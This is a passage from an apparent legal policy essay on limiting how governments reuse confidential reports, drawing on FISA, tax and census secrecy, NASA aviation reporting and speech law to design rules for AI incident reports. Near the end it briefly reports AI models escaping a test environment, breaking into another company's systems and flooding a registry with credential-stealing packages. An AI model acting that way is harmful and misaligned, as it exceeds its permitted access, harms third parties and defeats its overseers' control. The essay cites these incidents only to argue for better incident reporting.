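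The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) added that the police must in principle delete data when the case for which they collected it is over, unless the data has meanwhile given them a specific basis for another investigation. The rule is useful for AI safety because an agency that keeps every incident report indefinitely will eventually receive requests that nobody foresaw.

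### The wall between intelligence and prosecution

The American test grew out of a difference between two kinds of wiretap. A criminal wiretap requires evidence about a particular crime and lasts up to 30 days. A foreign intelligence wiretap under FISA requires evidence that the target is an agent of a foreign power, and could last up to 90 days against an American. Judges worried that prosecutors would use FISA to avoid the criminal rules.

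In *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung* (1980), which concerned surveillance that predated FISA, an appeals court held that the government could conduct surveillance without a criminal warrant only while it did so "primarily" for foreign intelligence reasons. Other courts then applied a similar test to FISA. Under this primary-purpose rule, prosecutors could use what a wiretap happened to reveal, but they could not direct the wiretap to build a case. The rule restricted the government's reasons for collecting information much more than its later use of that information.

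In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures to keep prosecutors from directing FISA surveillance. In *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the 9/11 Commission staff, reconstructs their history from internal memoranda and interviews, and shows that they allowed far more than their reputation suggests. The procedures required the FBI to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when an intelligence case produced reasonable signs of a significant federal crime. They did not restrict FBI agents from talking to each other, or cover information from the CIA or the National Security Agency. Their main restriction was on prosecutors' advice to agents, which could cover how to keep a future prosecution possible but could not steer the investigation towards one.

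Practice was much stricter than the procedures. The department's intelligence policy office, which presented wiretap applications to the special FISA court, had asked for the power to approve contacts between agents and prosecutors. The procedures did not grant it, but agents kept asking the office for permission, and it usually advised them not to make contact. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, had warned agents that unauthorised contact with prosecutors was a "career stopper". Between 1999 and 2001, three official reports found that the procedures were not working. In October and December 2000, Reno rejected proposals for reform because the intelligence policy office did not agree to them.

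The FISA court then added restrictions of its own. After learning of many errors in applications, it ordered that information from wiretaps related to Osama bin Laden could not go to prosecutors, or to FBI agents working on related criminal cases, without the court's permission. From November 2000, everyone who wanted to see FISA material had to acknowledge the restrictions by signing a form that one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

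### The 9/11 Commission's criticism

The case against the wall is that it helped keep experienced investigators away from a hijacker two weeks before the attacks. In August 2001 the FBI discovered that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom the CIA had linked to al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole wanted to join the search, but an FBI analyst told him that the wall prevented it because he worked on a criminal case. He replied by email that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand. The FBI gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. On 11 September Mihdhar and four other men hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon.

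The Commission's final report also argued that officials risked punishment for sharing information wrongly but gained little by sharing it well, so they had good personal reasons to withhold it. The Commission wanted agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Grewe adds that the separation had suited cases against spies, in which agents could finish gathering intelligence before prosecutors stepped in. Terrorism cases did not follow that order; prosecutors indicted bin Laden in 1998, and he went on planning attacks. According to OODA Loop, John Ashcroft, Reno's successor, told the Commission that the wall was the most important structural obstacle to preventing the September 11 attacks.

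Defenders of the restrictions reply that officials misread them. The Commission concluded that the agent could have joined the search, because the National Security Agency had cleared its information to be shared with him and he could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing Cole investigation. The Federation of American Scientists read Grewe's history as implying that changing the law might not fix the problem if the law hadn't caused it.

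This reply is right about Mihdhar but only partly defends the wall. The FISA court's orders of 2000 were real legal barriers, and the 1995 procedures had a serious defect if even the FBI's deputy director misunderstood them. Officials who fear for their careers will read a ban on some sharing as a ban on nearly all of it, and legislators should expect this when they estimate the harm a restriction will do. They could reduce that harm by naming the agencies that must receive urgent warnings and by protecting officials who share with them in good faith.

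### How the purpose test shrank

Congress relaxed the primary-purpose rule in October 2001. Officials had been required to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance, but now they only had to certify that it was "a significant purpose". The Justice Department had asked for an even weaker phrase, "a purpose". The FISA court still restricted what prosecutors could say to intelligence agents, and it required the FBI to invite the intelligence policy office to its meetings with prosecutors. The government appealed, for the first time in FISA's 24-year history.

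The government won in *In re Sealed Case* (2002), where the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review concluded that the statute had never required the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators. It reasoned that spying and terrorism are crimes, so evidence of them is also foreign intelligence, and that imprisoning a spy is one way to stop him. The court did find that Congress, by writing "significant" into the statute, had accepted a distinction between intelligence and prosecution that the original did not contain. But the remaining test is easy to pass, because the government only needs some intelligence aim besides prosecution, and it has one as long as it keeps open a realistic option of dealing with the target in another way.

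The court kept one firm limit, that officials may not use FISA to investigate "wholly unrelated ordinary crimes". A bank robbery that funds a terrorist's bomb is related, but one committed for personal gain presumably is not. The limit is hard to enforce because judges normally rely on a certificate signed by a senior official to establish the government's purpose. It also covers only the reason for starting a wiretap, so agents don't have to ignore an ordinary crime they happen to overhear. The dispute over purpose later shifted to the FBI's searches of messages already collected under section 702 of FISA.

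### One report and three requests

Suppose a law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to an AI safety office. A developer reports in confidence that its unreleased model gave a novice workable instructions for making a virus spread more easily. The report includes the test conversations, the names of the six employees who ran the tests, and the visa details of two of them, because the office asks about foreign access to dangerous models. A week later, a newspaper publishes a story about the test result.

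A biosecurity agency asks for the file so it can warn companies that sell synthetic DNA. A prosecutor wants it to find out who spoke to the newspaper, and an immigration agency wants it to check the two employees' visas. To compare the tests fairly, we also assume that the legislature has applied each one to everything in the file, including non-personal information.

| Who is asking | Compatibility | Re-collection | Primary purpose |
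|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leak prosecutor | Probably not, unless a statute authorises it | Depends on how serious the leak was | Yes, if she did not direct the collection |
| Immigration agency | No, unless a statute authorises it | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |

The biosecurity agency passes all three tests because it wants to prevent the harm that justified the report. The office should remove the employees' names, because the agency doesn't need them and removing them would prevent many later disputes.

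Under the compatibility test, the prosecutor's request has some link to the original purpose, since a leak about a dangerous virus could be dangerous. But the employees gave their names as part of a safety procedure, and one of them might go to prison as a result. A regulator would probably refuse the request. The prosecutor could then ask the legislature for a statute authorising the transfer. If that statute was necessary and proportionate, the compatibility test would no longer protect the employees.

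The re-collection test requires the prosecutor to explain what the leak revealed. If an employee had published the instructions for the virus, the threat to life would be comparable to the one that justified the reporting law, and the office could hand over the names. If the employee had revealed only that the developer was hiding a bad result, the state could hardly justify compelling a report on dangerous capabilities to find her. The immigration agency has an even weaker case, because a visa check does not justify opening a company's most secret test records. It could still use its ordinary powers to ask the employer for work permits.

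This result depends on treating the reporting duty as an intrusive power. The German court developed its test for covert surveillance, and a government lawyer could argue that requiring a written report is much less intrusive, so many ordinary purposes would justify it. A legislature that adopted the test for AI would need to state that only a comparable danger justifies reusing a safety report.

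The primary-purpose test gives the employees the least protection. The office collected the file for safety, so the test doesn't stop it from passing the file on afterwards. The test matters only if another agency influences what the office collects. If the prosecutor asked the office to demand a list of everyone who opened the test results, the demand would be unlawful under the old primary-purpose rule because its main aim is to catch the leaker. It would probably be lawful under the "significant purpose" rule, because a safety office has a real interest in knowing who can reach dangerous instructions.

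Of the three, the re-collection test suits AI safety reports best. It lets urgent warnings through and makes other agencies show that their purpose is important enough. However, an official must judge how important each purpose is, perhaps quickly as an outbreak begins. For the most sensitive items, a legislature may prefer to ban sharing with certain recipients, as laws protecting tax and census records do.

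### Reuse through a trained model

All three tests were designed for records, but an agency can also pass on what it has learned from records by training a model on them. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want purpose limitation to cover this. They imagine a university hospital that records psychiatric patients' voices, with their consent, and trains a model to detect depression from speech. An insurance company buys the model and runs it on people who telephone to apply for a policy.

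The GDPR does little to stop the sale. If the hospital has properly anonymised the data and the model, neither counts as personal data, so the hospital can pass on both. The regulation applies when the insurer analyses a particular caller, but the insurer can ask her to consent, and she may have to agree if she wants insurance. The original patients may suffer no harm. The people harmed are callers whose voices were never in the training data, and a rule that protects only the patients would not protect them.

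Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. First, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Second, before training a model on a dataset, it would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. The second rule would stop the insurer from buying the anonymised recordings to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also suggest that developers register models with a supervisory authority if the models could be reused in high-risk ways.

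An AI safety office could easily create the same problem. Suppose it uses customers' conversations from incident reports to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to recognise people seeking help with dangerous viruses. The immigration agency then asks for a copy to screen visa applicants' messages. Even if the office never shares the conversations, sharing the classifier would give the agency much of their value. The classifier will also make mistakes, and a biology student who asks an innocent question could lose her visa.

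The proposal would prevent that transfer, but it is stricter than the GDPR because it does not allow reuse for compatible purposes. Read literally, it might stop the office from lending the classifier to a health agency that wanted to detect accidental poisonings. It is also much harder to apply to frontier models. Developers train those on internet text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons, so the text has no single original purpose that could limit how the model is used.

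A legislature could avoid some of this strictness by applying the German test to models trained on safety reports. Under that test, an agency could receive the classifier only if its purpose would have justified collecting the customers' conversations. The health agency might qualify if lives were at risk, but the immigration agency would not.

Enforcement would still be difficult, because a recipient can copy a model in minutes and build it into a larger system. Regulators do have one strong remedy, which is to order a model's deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. A safety statute could give courts the same power over models that officials had trained or shared unlawfully, provided agencies kept a record of who received each copy.

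## Bans on sharing information, and how they fared under pressure

A legislature that doesn't trust officials to weigh one purpose against another can forbid them to share information at all. But legislatures rarely enact a ban without exceptions, because some requests are clearly good. An agency that badly wants the information will then look for an exception that fits.

Confidentiality can also mean either keeping a record from the public, including newspapers and competitors, or preventing other government officials from seeing it or acting on it. The two are easy to confuse, but a law can provide either one without the other.

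### Tax returns before and after Nixon

For most of the twentieth century, American tax returns were largely secret from the public but not from the government. A 1910 law allowed inspection only on the president's order, but presidents seldom resisted agencies that wanted more information. By the 1960s, according to a U.S. Treasury history of the law, returns had become "a generalized governmental asset". In 1973 President Nixon issued orders allowing the Department of Agriculture to inspect the returns of every farmer in the country "for statistical purposes". He revoked the orders a year later, after hostile hearings in Congress. Watergate investigators meanwhile found that his staff had asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for information about his political enemies.

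In 1976 Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code and took the decision about who could see tax returns away from the president. The fiercest debate was over prosecutors' access to returns when investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Senator Russell Long wanted them to have easy access because "it is all one Government". Senator Lowell Weicker's side answered that people fill in their returns for the IRS and no one else. Under the resulting compromise, tax information "shall be confidential" and officials may not disclose it except as the tax code authorises, but thirteen subsections of exceptions follow.

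The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* sets out two main ways for federal investigators to get tax information for investigating non-tax crimes. One is a court order, which requires a judge to find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that investigators cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. The other is a written request from the head of an agency or a senior Justice Department official, which needs no judge but gives access to less information. The request must contain the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal basis of the investigation and the specific reason why the information is relevant. The IRS may give the information only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, "solely" for use in it. If a request meets all these conditions, the law requires the IRS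 to comply.

Congress also allowed for emergencies. The IRS may warn the police about an imminent danger of death or injury without waiting for a request.

An official who wilfully leaks tax information commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and automatic dismissal. Looking at a return without authority has also been a crime since 1997. The IRS must record most disclosures to other agencies, and it can stop sharing with an agency that fails to protect the information.

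These rules survived earlier pressure, according to a court brief by 115 Members of Congress (2026) who oppose sharing tax records for immigration enforcement. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted the addresses of about 500,000 men who had apparently not registered for a possible military draft. The IRS's deputy chief counsel advised that the "more defensible legal position" was to refuse. In 2006 two senators proposed amendments to give immigration officials some access to tax information, but both amendments failed. This history does not show how the courts would have read the exception, because the IRS's own lawyers had advised caution.

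### The address agreement of April 2025

In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed an agreement for the IRS to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people. ICE would submit names and addresses, and the IRS would check them against its records. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026).

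The IRS had useful records because it had spent decades persuading immigrants to pay tax. People who cannot get a social security number can file with a special taxpayer number, and they filed about 3.8 million returns for 2022. The IRS had told them that the number was only for tax and did not show their immigration status.

In summer 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes the procedure, citing a sworn statement by an IRS official. In 42,695 cases, about 90% of the disclosures, the IRS matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing addresses. It required only that ICE's address field contain a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code. Some entries read "Unknown Address". Thomson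 Reuters reported that a judge later remarked that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received someone's address. The IRS estimated that ICE's file had incomplete or insufficient addresses for under 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed, but it had not compared addresses for the rest of the 42,695 either.

A single ICE employee received all the results. The government argued that this met the "personally and directly engaged" condition because an investigation can begin with a broad look at an agency's data. Under that interpretation, one employee could count as personally investigating more than a million people.

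### Why the court rulings seem to conflict

The D.C. Circuit considered the arrangement twice in 2026 and reached opposite results. On 24 February, in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, it declined to block the agreement. The challengers argued that Congress had never meant the written-request exception to provide only addresses, especially in bulk. The judges found the text "crystal clear". The exception excludes information that taxpayers supply, but a separate clause adds back a taxpayer's identity, which the tax code defines to include a mailing address. The court gave little weight to the IRS's older view that a request for only an address was invalid.

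On 8 September, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, a unanimous appeals panel upheld a November 2025 order by Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington. The order blocked the procedure the IRS had actually used to share taxpayer data with ICE. The panel said the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the statute, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The procedure did not require ICE to give the taxpayer's address, and it did not restrict the results to people working on the investigations. The judges called the government's complaint that the order obstructed law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

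The two rulings are consistent because the February panel judged only the text of the agreement, which repeated the statute's conditions. In practice, the IRS ignored those conditions. ICE can probably still get a person's address if its request names her, gives an address for her and identifies the criminal investigation. The order mainly prevents ICE from making a million such requests without anyone checking them.

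The written-request exception covers criminal investigations, but most deportations are civil proceedings. The same ICE officers may work on both, and an address is equally useful for either. On 5 February, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from looking at or using the addresses they already held. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal and civil uses apart, according to Thomson Reuters. The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's argument would give it access to nearly anyone's tax returns. For now, the IRS may disclose addresses under this exception only in strict compliance with the statute and with advance notice to Kollar-Kotelly's court, and Talwani's order restricts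 how ICE can use the addresses it already has.

Section 6103 therefore failed to prevent the disclosures but stopped them after a few months. It worked in court because its conditions are specific. The judges only had to look at whether ICE had supplied an address and who had received the reply. Under a GDPR-style test, they would have had to decide why the administration wanted the addresses and whether immigration enforcement was compatible with collecting tax. But the IRS was supposed to check the address and the recipient before it disclosed anything, and by April 2025 its leaders no longer wanted to refuse.

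The damage to tax collection may last longer than the programme. The members of Congress cite an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that weaker confidentiality could cost $313 billion in revenue over ten years, as immigrants stop filing. The actual loss would depend on how many people are frightened away, but the estimate gives some idea of what a government can lose by breaking a promise of confidentiality.

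### A thousand dollars for each disclosure

*Internal Revenue Code § 7431* lets a taxpayer sue the United States if an official knowingly or negligently discloses or inspects her information unlawfully. If she wins, she gets at least $1,000 for each unlawful act, plus the costs of the case. If her actual losses are greater, she can claim those instead, with punitive damages for wilful or grossly negligent conduct. The minimum is useful because it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm done when an official learns where someone lives. If all 42,695 people whose addresses the IRS failed to check won $1,000 each, the government would owe about $42.7 million.

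The government is unlikely to pay anything close to that. It is not liable if the disclosure resulted from a "good faith, but erroneous" interpretation of section 6103. Its lawyers can point out that the D.C. Circuit approved their reading of part of the exception, although that does not explain why the IRS accepted requests without an address. A taxpayer also has to find out about the disclosure, and the IRS must tell her only if someone faces criminal charges or proposed discipline over it. Once she finds out, she has two years to sue. Someone who fears deportation may not want to sue the government that is looking for her.

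In September the D.C. Circuit warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosures. The criminal penalties depend on federal prosecutors, who work for the same administration. The warning may have more effect on career staff, who could still be at the IRS under another president.

### Census records in the Second World War

The US census has a simpler ban, which Congress suspended in 1942. The law allowed the Census Bureau to use individual answers only for statistics, and before the 1940 census President Roosevelt assured people in a proclamation that their answers could not harm them. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the army began planning to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast.

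In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any census record to another government agency "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The agency's head only had to ask in writing. The provision remained in force until 1947.

For decades afterwards, the bureau maintained that it had never released information about individual Japanese Americans. In work published in 2000, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson used archival records to show that the bureau had given the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block, and had lent it a senior statistician. The ordinary ban did not cover the counts because they contained no names, but they were detailed enough that soldiers hardly needed a list of names to find people.

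In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson reported that the bureau had also released names. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, while the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating a threat to the president. Within about a week the bureau supplied details of 79 people, including their addresses and occupations. This was legal under the 1942 Act. Seltzer and Anderson did not find a comparable list for the West Coast, where the block counts may have been enough.

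The bureau's director had told his advisers in January 1942, before the law changed, that he would provide names if the army found people missing. The ban was therefore weak even before Congress suspended it, because the official responsible for it sympathised with the request. An ordinary statute also cannot prevent Congress from amending it. Congress did so openly, during a war, when the records were most valuable to the army and the people in them had the least political support.

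The present ban, in section 9 of title 13 of the US Code, again restricts individual answers to statistical purposes. Other agencies cannot examine them, and courts cannot order the bureau to produce them. Employees who break the rule risk five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. In 2010 the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded that the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, did not override the ban. But the ban still does not cover most aggregate statistics. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau lawfully gave border officials counts of Arab Americans by city and postal code. After a public outcry, it tightened its procedures for such requests.

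### Aviation reports that the regulator cannot use

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has avoided this kind of failure since 1976, partly because it removes the information another agency would most want. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

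The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, then invited them to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

A pilot who files a report with NASA writes her name and telephone number on a strip at the top of the form so that analysts can call her if they need more detail. They then return the strip to her with a date stamp and remove other details that might identify her, such as the airline and the exact date. After that, NASA has no name to disclose to anyone. It has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who filed any of them.

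A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use these reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. The FAA can still pursue a pilot on other evidence, such as radar records. If it finds a violation, it will normally impose no penalty on a pilot who can show that she sent NASA a report within ten days. There are several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
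- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

The promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the relevant authorities with the names attached. Courts have also read "inadvertent" strictly. In 1979 an airline captain landed a passenger jet at the wrong town in Wyoming. He filed a report, but a federal appeals court upheld his suspension because it thought his carelessness amounted to recklessness.

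NASA removes identifying details from the reports and publishes many of them in a searchable database. The public can read about the mistake, but the regulator cannot use the report against the person who admitted it, which is almost the reverse of how the tax system worked before 1976.

The legal protection is weaker than it looks because the FAA could change its own regulation and its policy on penalties. It has good reason not to, since pilots would stop reporting almost at once and the FAA would lose warnings that it cannot get from radar. The reporting system has also never faced pressure like that on tax and census records, because few politicians gain much by punishing a pilot for misreading a chart. Its record is good evidence that people will report their mistakes if they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that such a promise would hold if a president were determined to break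 it.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows much more reuse. Companies can send the government technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a computer that distributes malware. They must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. In return, the Act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the reports from public records requests.

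Federal agencies may use the information "solely" for a list of purposes:

- protecting computer systems, and identifying threats or security weaknesses
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from it
- protecting children from serious threats
- investigating fraud, identity theft, hacking, espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

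This list is closed but broad, because it includes several purposes specific to prosecutors. Privacy groups objected to those purposes in 2015, and to the automatic distribution of reports to seven departments and agencies, including Defense and Justice. Regulators face stricter limits. They cannot use a report to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. Inspectors general review how agencies handle the information, but companies have no equivalent of the taxpayer's $1,000 claim.

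The law's main difficulty has been its expiry date. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, after senators failed to agree on a renewal. Congress revived it in November until the end of January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September 2026, so protection for anything shared after that date depends on another renewal. Information that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after a lapse. That is a sensible rule for any temporary reporting law, because a company cannot take back its report when the law expires.

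Legal protection has not been enough to sustain information sharing. Although the law remained in force, the number of threat indicators in the government's main automated sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, largely because an important participant had stopped contributing over security concerns.

### What happens to an AI incident report

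The current rules for AI incident reports do more to keep them from the public than to limit what officials do with them.

| Law or bill | Secrecy from the public | Who may receive a report | Limits on use inside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exempt from public records requests; the public gets an annual summary | The governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies | No list of permitted uses |
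| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Confidential reporting; Congress and the president get anonymised annual totals | Staff with a "specific need to know"; state attorneys general who opt in | No list of permitted uses |

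SB 53 resembles the tax law before 1976. A newspaper cannot demand an incident report, but a state agency could receive one and use it in an unrelated dispute with the developer. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticises SB 53 for not letting California share reports with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. Both criticisms are fair, and California could address both by publishing the technical lesson from an incident, as NASA does, while restricting what officials may do to the company that reported it.

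Article 78 of the AI Act is stricter about how much information officials collect and how long they keep it, but it contains no general ban on using that information for another purpose while they have it. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires officials to use the information they collect from large technology platforms only for the purposes of that Act, with specified exceptions. A similar sentence in the AI Act would have given developers a much clearer rule to rely on.

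The FRONTIER Act's phrase "need to know" does not specify what the official must need the information for. A prosecutor hunting for a leaker, for example, needs to know who ran the tests. In the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports may also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. There is a good reason to let the same officials do both, since a regulator could hardly enforce honest reporting if it could never use a false report as evidence. But section 4 does not limit those officials to such cases. Congress could let them use a report to prove that the developer lied in it, but forbid them to use it in an ordinary consumer lawsuit.

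The bill also has no separate body like NASA to collect reports. They would go to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary could halt the reporting developer's model. The department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Complete separation would be dangerous, because the official who can stop a model needs to know quickly if it has escaped its developer's control. Aviation law deals with a similar problem by excluding accidents from the promise. An AI law could likewise send reports of serious incidents straight to the regulator and let a separate body collect reports of near misses, in which a safeguard failed but nobody was hurt.

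LawAI notes that three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident cover only events that have already caused physical harm, and it recommends that developers report near misses as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about this, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents had flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the May incident. It also suggests that the AI Office could encourage reporting by treating developers that disclose all their incidents as acting in good faith, a mild version of aviation's waiver of penalties for people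 who report incidents.

Removing names would work less well for AI companies than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which developer had a particular accident. Annual totals have the same weakness as the census block counts if only one developer had an incident that year. Anonymity is much more practical for the employees who ran a test or raised the alarm. A safety office could leave their names out of the main file and delete their contact details once it had finished asking questions, so that it would have no identifying details to give the leak prosecutor or the immigration agency.

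A ban on particular uses is more realistic for the developer itself. The tax case suggests that the ban's conditions should be easy to check. For example, the law could require a written request that names the incident, the official who will read the report and the permitted purpose. Officials should also be able to send urgent warnings without a request, as the IRS can when someone's life is in danger.

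Such a ban could still fail when a report is shared abroad. Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, and LawAI sees this as a way for American officials to learn about incidents that their own laws don't cover. But the foreign regulator has to guarantee only "an adequate level of confidentiality", which it could do by keeping the report from the public. Unless the agreement also limits how the information is used, an American agency could obtain a safety report that OpenAI had sent to the Commission and use it in a dispute over a military contract.

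## Keeping speech and viewpoint out of the criteria

Limits on sharing protect what developers reveal to the government, but they don't stop officials from using a safety power to control what the public reads. Frontier models mostly produce text, so if a statute lets officials act against "harmful" output, they can treat an unwelcome opinion as a harm unless the law prevents it.

### From dangerous text to unwelcome text

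Only a few companies make frontier models, and one change in training can alter the answers all of a model's users receive. Users may never notice the change, because there is no missing article or editor's resignation to alert them, as there might be when a newspaper is censored.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. When users ask the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests, it suggests talking about something else. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, calls this true censorship and contrasts it with stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon. The two cases are easy to tell apart, but a loosely worded security assessment can cover both.

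American courts distinguish between laws that regulate speech based on its content and laws that do not. A content-based law must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws do. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise at night, need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts are most hostile to laws that favour one view over another.

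### Three ways to draft the limit

- *Leaving content out of the trigger.* Officials may act only on facts that don't depend on a message, such as a model's ability to break into a power station's computers.
- *Exempting protected material.* The power may be broad, but it does not extend to a listed category, such as books or private letters.
- *Forbidding censorship in general terms.* The statute denies officials any power to censor and leaves the courts to decide what censorship is.

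Leaving speech out of the criteria works only if the rest of the trigger is narrow. A statute that never mentions speech but covers "harm to society" still lets an official act against a false news story. An exemption works even if the trigger is broad, but its drafters have to predict which kinds of material will need protection. A general ban avoids that problem but gives judges very little to check.

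### TikTok and the exemption for informational materials

IEEPA, the emergency law that President Trump used for tariffs, contains a well-tested exemption. Since 1977 the law has given the president no power over personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress also exempted the import and export of "informational materials", such as publications, films and posters. In 1994 it extended the exemption to every "format or medium of transmission". The president may not regulate this material "directly or indirectly", although Congress left him some controls on exports that could help spread weapons.

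In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then banned app stores from distributing it and internet companies from hosting it. The government said that China might collect Americans' data and that the Chinese Communist Party might use the app for propaganda. Courts blocked all the bans before they took effect.

In one of the cases, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who earned money from their TikTok videos won in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The government argued that it was regulating deals between companies and that any effect on users' videos was incidental. Judge Wendy Beetlestone still considered that effect, because the restrictions would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos on the app. When the government objected that her reading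 would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she answered that Congress had intended to create one.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result by looking at the government's aims. He reasoned that officials can regulate something "indirectly" only if they are trying to control it. In the government's own documents, propaganda was listed as a target, and the data of concern was described as "text, images, video, and audio". He suggested that the government might be able to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its newspapers. But it could not use IEEPA to close the paper in order to keep out Russian propaganda, even by forbidding other companies to sell it ink.

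Nichols's test is easier to evade than Beetlestone's, because officials can leave any mention of propaganda out of the file next time, and careful wording would not help them under her test. However, almost any sanction on a communications company affects speech somewhat, and Beetlestone accepted that the boundary will not always be clear. An earlier court had let the government stop a businessman from travelling to Cuba to arrange imports of political posters, because travel was too remote from the posters.

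In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The exemption in IEEPA did not apply to the new law, so TikTok had to rely on the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The Court held that protecting the data of 170 million users was a content-neutral reason for the law. The government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating which videos people saw, and the justices assumed that this reason might be content-based. They upheld the law because Congress would have passed it to protect the data alone, which is the "but for" test applied to a legislature.

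The exemption therefore stopped a president acting alone, and the ban had to wait more than three years for a vote in Congress. That is about as much as any statutory limit can do. (Trump, back in office, then repeatedly postponed enforcing the ban while his administration negotiated a sale.)

The exemption could also obstruct a real safety measure. Suppose a foreign company offers Americans a chatbot that gives novices effective help with nerve agents, and the president uses IEEPA to block it. On Beetlestone's reading, the company could object that the order also stops millions of people from receiving ordinary text. The government's best counterargument comes from a 2011 appeals ruling she discussed, which protected mass-produced material but let the Treasury regulate material custom-made for a particular buyer. If courts treated a chatbot's answers as custom-made because each is written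 for one user, the government could block the nerve agent instructions, but it could also block a foreign chatbot's political answers. An AI statute with a similar exemption should specify whether it covers generated text, and make a separate exception for help with weapons.

### The FCC and the public interest

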